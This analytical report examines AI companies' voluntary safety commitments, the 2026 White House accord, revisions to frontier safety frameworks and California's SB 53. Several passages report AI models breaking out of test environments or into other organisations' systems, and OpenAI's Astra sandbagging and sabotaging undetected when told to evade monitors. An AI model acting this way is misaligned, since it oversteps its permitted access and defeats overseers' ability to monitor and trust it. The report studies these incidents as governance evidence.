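Britain updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the additions included more Chinese companies, among them MiniMax. There were now twenty signatories, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Of the four new ones, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks by December 2025, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

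Three days before the deadline, the only visible government activity was recruiting signatories. Neither host seems to have publicly named the companies that had delivered nothing, given them a new date or asked them for an explanation. The official British page lists who signed but not who delivered. Non-profits named the companies instead, but few of an AI company's customers had any reason to act on this, whereas banks do react to the FATF's grey list.

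In the waiver model, this counts as six unexplained waivers. A company that started with no view about penalties would now put the chance of one at 1/8, down from 1/2. That drop probably overstates how much companies learned, because few of the signatories can have expected a penalty. The companies that published on time did so for other reasons, such as reputation, pressure from staff, or the hope of shaping later laws.

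### xAI's framework, from draft to law

The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more informative than the six blanks because it set itself a second date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI publishes a draft and promises a revised version within three months |
| 10 May 2025 | The three months run out with no new version |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4, its most capable model at the time |
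| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes a final framework |
| 30 December 2025 | Date on the next version |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework |

The draft gave xAI something to show for Paris, though it applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. In effect, xAI had extended its own deadline. It missed the new date by 102 days and published the final text more than six months after the original deadline. xAI faced no penalty beyond bad publicity, some of it from safety researchers at rival companies, who criticised it in July for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Grok 4 was in public use before xAI had a finished framework to apply to it.

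The August text was more specific than most. xAI set limits under which its model would answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. An outsider with access to the model could check these figures, which is an advantage over a threshold like "meaningful uplift". But the limit on dangerous requests measures how often a model refuses, and a model that refuses 96 percent of the time may still be capable of explaining how to make the weapon. The honesty limit is very lenient. METR also quotes xAI as saying that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures, which is not a promise to use them.

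xAI missed two voluntary deadlines and then met a legal one two days early. The timing of the December version makes it likely that xAI had the California law in mind. But the dates are not a fair comparison of voluntary and legal deadlines, because the tasks were not equally hard. By December xAI had a complete framework and only had to revise it, whereas in February it was starting almost from nothing.

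It is also unclear what prompted the August version. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had taken effect on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. xAI may therefore have been fulfilling its Seoul pledge very late, or responding fairly quickly to the EU rules. If it was responding to the EU rules, it never finished a framework without a law to prompt it, and the case for legal deadlines is stronger than the December version alone would suggest.

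Nine of the original signatories, however, published on time with no law requiring it, so a voluntary date was enough for them. The xAI sequence is better evidence about reluctant companies, for which a promise to a summit was too weak, than about signatories in general. It also comes from one company, which has not explained its timing, and it concerns only publication. A company can publish a safety framework two days before a law takes effect and still ignore the framework when a model crosses a threshold.

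### Promises with no date at all

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the earlier American pledges had no due dates. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of models before release and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Others joined later, for a total of sixteen companies.

Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero, which implies that the other five averaged about 54 percent (16 × 17 ÷ 5).

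A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The company may still protect its models, since companies have decent reasons not to describe their security in detail. But nobody outside the companies, including the researchers, can distinguish secrecy from neglect, which is a problem for a public commitment.

The 53 percent is not directly comparable with the Seoul figures because the companies and tasks differ. Without a deadline, a company with a low score could still say after two years that it was working on the commitment, and nobody could prove it late. By 11 February 2025, by contrast, anyone could name the Seoul signatories that had no framework.

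### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord also had no dates at first. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and he and administration officials helped with the wording. The companies therefore had a large part in writing the obligations they accepted, which is a strong case of the selection Downs and colleagues warned about. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both published their Seoul frameworks on time, did not sign, although Satya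 Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
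2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks and large companies manage financial risk in much the same way, with one group running the controls, another checking them and an outside auditor checking both. This structure addresses a weakness in the Seoul commitments, which allowed a company to publish a framework without putting anyone in charge of testing it. But only the auditor is outside the company, and it reports to the company's board. The accord does not require anyone to tell the public or the government what the auditor found.

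Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke more sternly of "consequences" for companies that fell short. However, the text of the accord contained no penalties.

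### The December dates

The accord had no deadlines for its first 65 days. On 3 December the six companies met the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on five commitments with dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". How much it adds depends on the wording of the commitments, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* takes from the White House statement.

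| Due | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company discloses |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only what the company discloses |
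| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company reports it |

The first four are firm dates. The last is an aim, so a company that tries for January but whose board committee meets in March has not broken its promise. Some news reports missed this distinction. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says the companies "must" hold the board meeting, and IT之家 described a pledge to set up the committees by the target date. If a committee is late, readers of these reports will think the company has missed a deadline, but the company will be able to point to the word "aim".

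Hiring an auditor is also a much smaller step than completing an audit. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, meet its own deadline and receive the first findings a year later. It could also give its auditor little access to its models, because the published commitments do not specify what the auditor may see or what counts as independent.

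The order of the dates makes this worse, because the companies will hire auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to set the minimum standards that an auditor would check them against. If the board committees meet in January, they will probably review compliance without audit results. Their first meetings may still be useful for setting the auditor's terms, but the committees won't be able to determine whether the controls work.

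The control roadmap may be the most valuable of the five. The companies have to announce it, so outsiders can see on 1 January which ones have not done so. According to Stan, it includes a timeline, and according to The News International, the roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. A roadmap with a timeline sets milestones, much like the railways' yearly plans, but there is no regulator to publish progress or fine a company for falling behind.

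The companies had only 28 days to find an auditor and form a team, which suggests that these first steps are easy. The Seoul signatories had nearly nine months to write a document. Large AI companies already have safety staff, and some already use outside evaluators, so they may need to do little more than rename a team and sign a contract. Easy early deadlines can still be useful because they start a process and create a record, but meeting them is weak evidence that companies will meet harder ones.

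### Who would notice a miss

None of the accord's deadlines had arrived by 6 December 2026, and no public document names anyone who will check whether the companies meet them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) mentions a working group on the accord run by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This group is the most likely to do the checking. It could quickly ask all six companies to name their auditors and publish the answers, but whether it will is unknown.

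The task force, under Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is also building a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other incidents. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". But the warning was about incidents, and a company whose only failure is not hiring an auditor has no incident to report.

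Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could check whether companies keep their pledges, but he gave no details about its members.

The White House has reasons both to press a company that misses a deadline and to leave it alone. The Straits Times cites a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so a visible failure could embarrass the president who signed the accord. But the administration also wants data centres to grow rapidly, and AI executives are among its allies' biggest donors. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump.

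Legislation is probably the most credible threat, since the companies themselves accepted that the accord might become law. But a new law would apply to all the companies, including those that met every date, so a late company would bear only part of the burden created by its delay. That gives the punctual signatories a reason to press the late one, as parties to the ozone treaty did with Russia. However, they are also its competitors, and may prefer to stay quiet about the delay to avoid a public dispute that could lead Congress to legislate.

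*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last of the companies' deadlines. Officials can therefore consider the companies' record when they decide whether self-regulation is enough, if someone has compiled it by then. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its October meeting.

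## How AI companies revised their own safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised the frontier safety frameworks they published before the Paris summit. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since September 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause work on a model it could not make safe. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, less than two weeks after finding that it could not rule out its highest risk level for one of its models. Most deadlines in these frameworks apply only once a trigger is met, so a company can avoid missing a deadline by changing the trigger early enough.

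### How a framework sets a deadline

A framework requires a company to have certain safeguards in place by the time a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, by the time a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the company must have filters that block dangerous requests and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model. Some thresholds only delay release, while others also apply during training.

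The company controls this deadline because it chooses the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rule. Russia also supplied its own figures to the ozone treaty's committee, but it could not change its deadline.

Some rewriting is justified, because the first frameworks described dangers that nobody had yet seen in a real model and were bound to get some details wrong. But companies will announce a better policy whether they are correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

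### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models available then, and the stricter ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if a model was about to become too dangerous for its safeguards.

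A year later the company reviewed its own record and disclosed four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates:

| Lapse | Anthropic's remedy |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | It extended the limit to six months |
| It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy | It clarified the rule |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | It began tracking such gaps |
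| One set of tests was not designed to give the required sixfold safety margin | It dropped the fixed margin |

The lapses were small, and outsiders would probably never have heard of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. It said the three-month limit had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, which is plausible. The longer limit also means that a model could cross a threshold up to six months before a test reveals it, unless a large increase in training effort prompts an earlier test.

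The same revision, version 2.0, loosened the promise to pause. The 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. This clause was in a footnote, which isn't among the eleven version 2.0 changes described in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

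Anthropic made two further changes just before ASL-3 first applied, on 22 May 2025. One was on 31 March, when it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than from theft.

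That may be right, but it shows only that theft is the smaller of two risks. An insider who stole a model could also publish it, giving many people a copy without safeguards. With eight days to go, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had refined its view of the threat or found that it could not meet the standard. Anthropic did put the rest of ASL-3 in place, including filters on users' requests and the model's answers, so the triggered deadline had a real effect.

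### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its safety policy. It kept its commitment to ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies do. The stronger safeguards for more capable models, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone.

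Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

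Another reason was that federal action on safety had stalled. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest standards, citing a report in which the research institute RAND called the top level of security "currently not possible".

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

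Anthropic replaced the pause with two new duties. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

A conditional promise to delay also survives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out two situations in which the company would hold back a highly capable model until it was safe enough:

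- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards.

Neither case covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which seems the most likely situation and is the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic has since added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

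Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They think the competition problem is real and that Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway. As they see it, the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause later, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

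They still have serious concerns. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was real, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release won't have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outside review is required only if a model passes a very high threshold and Anthropic has also cut important information from the public report.

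The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concludes that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, even if it keeps every promise in the policy. For the most dangerous capabilities, the policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, but he objects, "They decide what is a good argument." He accepts that nobody can list every red line in advance, but thinks people should worry about a company that can't state any.

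Many readers had also taken the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not correct them. If so, the company benefited for more than two years from a promise that looked stronger than it was, which is a reason to trust its new promises somewhat less.

The timing of one change supports the critics. The old policy had a threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a full written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. However, Anthropic had just published a report on that model's potential for sabotage, which included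 much of what the written case would have covered, even though the policy did not yet require one.

The argument about competition is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. The difference in 2026 was that the higher thresholds were close and the safeguards looked expensive. So version 3.0 was partly a response to evidence and partly a retreat from that expense, and Anthropic more or less admits both in its own account.

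### The roadmap's first eight months

The roadmap turned part of Anthropic's policy into fixed-date deadlines. Anthropic's archive *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and date of each goal the company has finished or changed.

| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
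| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Finished |
| Systematic checks that the Claude models follow their published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
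| Automated search for jailbreaks that beats human testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a fairly good record. The most impressive result is the automated jailbreak search, because Anthropic had described it as a research problem that might not work out. Anthropic compared the system with people competing for cash rewards, using eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but it had named the test in advance.

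Anthropic granted itself an extension on the research environment. Ten days before the goal was due, it announced a delay of four and a half months and said it was moving the staff to basic security improvements. It gave notice, a reason and a new date, which is more than most countries gave before they missed the Paris deadline. But nobody outside the company had to agree to the delay, and the final version left out most of the physical security that Anthropic had planned to simulate.

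Anthropic did worst on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. It then retired the goal without replacing it with a new alignment goal, though it still plans to keep the public constitution up to date.

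Anthropic had said it would try not to weaken goals simply because it could not meet them. It says it changed these two goals for other reasons. Outsiders can't easily check that, since a company that runs out of time can usually say that other work was more important.

Anthropic's harder deadlines are still ahead. It aims to have near-complete monitoring of its AI development by 1 January 2027 and a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. The largest security goal may therefore be due several months after models gain the capability that makes it urgent.

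### How the research threshold moved

Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This progress compounds. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, two years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so a model would have to help achieve an 81-fold increase in one year.

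Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, in July, added a comparison with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose progress used to run at 100 units a year and would have slowed to 50 without AI, but AI keeps it at 100. Progress is then twice what it would have been, which meets the threshold in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 200 units a year.

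Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace would not be a sign of it. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but the same threshold also determines when outside review can become compulsory and when Anthropic's promises to delay can apply. Raising the threshold postpones both, and Anthropic raised it about six months before it thinks a model might plausibly reach it.

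Other revisions made the policy stricter or are hard to classify. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It lowered the required harm from far worse than COVID-19 to about as harmful, but raised the required model capability from "significantly help" to replacing a world-leading specialist. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has cut material from a public Risk Report. It also lets the company show the complete report to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

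### OpenAI's rival clause

OpenAI added its own competition clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its footnote. It said it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause could apply even to models with a "critical" risk. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium". OpenAI also stopped treating mass persuasion as a risk under the framework and left it to its terms of service.

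OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The public announcement is useful because OpenAI would have to explain the waiver instead of making it quietly. The weakness is that OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions were met.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In that case, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's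 leadership makes the final decision.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply that rule to a model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities for Astra |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and says it will revise the framework |
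| 28 August | It restarts its large training run |
| 1 September | It confirms the Critical rating and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI disclosed its doubts quickly. It reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It treated "cannot rule out" as reason enough to act, which guards against reading a borderline result as negative.

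It is less clear whether OpenAI then followed its own rule. It paused only the Astra development activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. That complies with the rule if OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. But the 2025 framework left that standard to be written later, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company defined and began implementing the new requirements over the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all development until the standard was complete.

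OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The pause is therefore also weaker evidence for the framework than it seems, because an embarrassing public incident might have forced one without any framework. The Critical finding more clearly led to stricter isolation for Astra and monitoring whenever it used tools.

OpenAI says that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research and that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A triggered deadline and an incident together delayed a leading company for weeks in a competitive market. This is the best evidence so far that such deadlines can constrain companies, although 27 days from the first warning to release is a short delay for the framework's highest risk level.

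Some safeguards were much better than before. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, though about one in twelve still got through. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI notes that it found this mostly by telling the model to misbehave, and that Astra otherwise respected its limits more reliably than its predecessor. But monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, and OpenAI alone judged those safeguards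 sufficient. It did not use the rival clause as a justification.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, now that models were reaching thresholds it had imagined years earlier. There is a good technical reason to do so, because Critical is the top level and the framework has no further trigger for a model much better at hacking than Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* described a specialised security model, introduced in November, as a major leap. But a company that rewrites the rules for its highest risk level just after reaching it also has an obvious reason to soften them.

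OpenAI rewrote its voluntary safety policy. In May, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic keeps a similar document.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's best-known lapse was releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, to the public about three weeks before publishing any safety document for it. The model came out on 25 March 2025 and the document on 16 April. Critics called the document thin, and Google published a fuller one at the end of the month. Google had described the March release as experimental and said that documentation would come with the full release. In August, dozens of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

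The dispute was about what counts as a "release", the event that made the report due. If a model is released when the public can use it, Google was late, but if it is released when an experimental phase ends, Google was free to decide when the report was due. The first meaning makes more sense for safety, because an experimental model in public hands can do the same harm as a finished one.

Google has also both loosened and tightened its framework. In February 2025 it said its adoption of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a year before Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. It also expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control.

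Meta's thresholds took competitors into account from the start. Its February 2025 framework said that Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, such as one using a biological weapon. A model that only matches a rival's dangerous ability doesn't meet that test. Meta therefore needed no escape clause, because a rival's release could keep the threshold from ever applying. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of human control over a model.

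All four companies thus made their safety obligations depend partly on what competitors do. This makes sense for each company individually, but when all of them do it, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the rest.

### Outside grades

Two outside projects have graded the companies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

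The scores are low partly because the study compared the frameworks with nuclear and aviation safety rules, which had decades to develop. The study also graded only documents. Its detailed criteria are more useful than the total scores for judging revisions, because someone could use them to score the versions before and after a change and see which promises disappeared.

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff gather public information and companies' survey answers, and a panel of independent experts then assigns grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and the highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. The panel has more to credit when a company discloses more, and the grades depend heavily on what the panel considers adequate.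 Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's experience with Astra.

### Telling learning from retreat

Four tests help to distinguish a company that has learned something from one that is avoiding a cost.

Timing is the easiest to check. A change made long before the company nears a threshold is more likely to reflect new thinking, because the company doesn't yet know what the old rule would have required it to give up. If the company makes the change days before the rule applies, it deserves suspicion even if the argument for it is good.

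When a company revises its safety framework, its stated reason should concern the danger, and outsiders should be able to check it. For example, experts can examine a claim that an attack is less likely than the company thought. A claim that rivals aren't taking the same precaution may be true, but it doesn't make the model safer.

A company that is genuinely correcting a safety commitment usually replaces it with one that covers the same risk and is at least as easy to check. A new report on a danger is useful, but it does not replace a promise to stop.

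Finally, someone without a stake in the outcome should review the change before it takes effect. Anthropic's board approves each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but both bodies are part of the company's governance.

| Revision | Timing | Main reason | Replacement duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, longer testing interval, October 2024 | Just after a three-day miss | Quality of tests | Tests at longer intervals |
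| OpenAI, rival clause, April 2025 | Before any model had reached High | Competition | Public notice of any adjustment |
| Anthropic, insiders excluded, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard applied | Nature of the threat | None |
| Anthropic, end of the pause, February 2026 | Before a pause was needed, but with one threshold close | Competition and unclear tests | Risk Reports and dated goals |
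| Anthropic, research threshold raised, July 2026 | About six months before a model might reach it | Purpose of the threshold | None |

None of the five changes had a published independent review before taking effect. The longer testing interval looks most like learning, since the reason was technical and the duty to test remained. The May 2025 exclusion looks most like retreat, although its direct effect on safety may have been small. The end of the pause is the most important change. It is also the hardest to classify, because Anthropic explained it at length and took on real new duties, but none of those duties would stop a dangerous release.

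The tests are less reliable for changes that tighten a rule, because companies also make those late and without review. OpenAI added new monitoring only after the Hugging Face break-in, and that change was not a retreat. In OpenAI's rewritten framework, the most informative detail will be whether a Critical model still requires the company to halt development until the safeguards are ready.

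## AI laws with deadlines: California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow the current version of their safety frameworks, though companies can still rewrite them. The law took effect on schedule, but the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems six days before the first of them would have applied. California's deadline was much easier to keep because most companies already had the documents they needed to meet it, while the European duties relied on technical standards that were late.

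### What SB 53 requires

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and that the state's attorney general enforces it. Companies had 94 days from the signing to prepare.

The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would be just over the line:

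6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶

The duty to have a framework applies only to large frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The main duties with dates are:

| Duty | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | From 1 January 2026 |
| Publish a major change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
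| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement" and publish its framework, according to the bill's official summary, reproduced by the California news organisation CalMatters. Because developers must implement their frameworks, triggered deadlines that used to be voluntary now have legal force. If a framework says a model needs a certain safeguard before release, releasing the model without it can break state law.

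But the company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Because the law allows weak promises and punishes companies for breaking strict ones, companies have a reason to write vaguer frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents about their legal duties, perhaps partly to limit what a court could hold them to.

The 15-day limit has a different weakness. It runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and report them later. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

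SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count too, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may therefore not have to report an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, so SB 53 does little to name companies publicly.

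### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue in that quarter.

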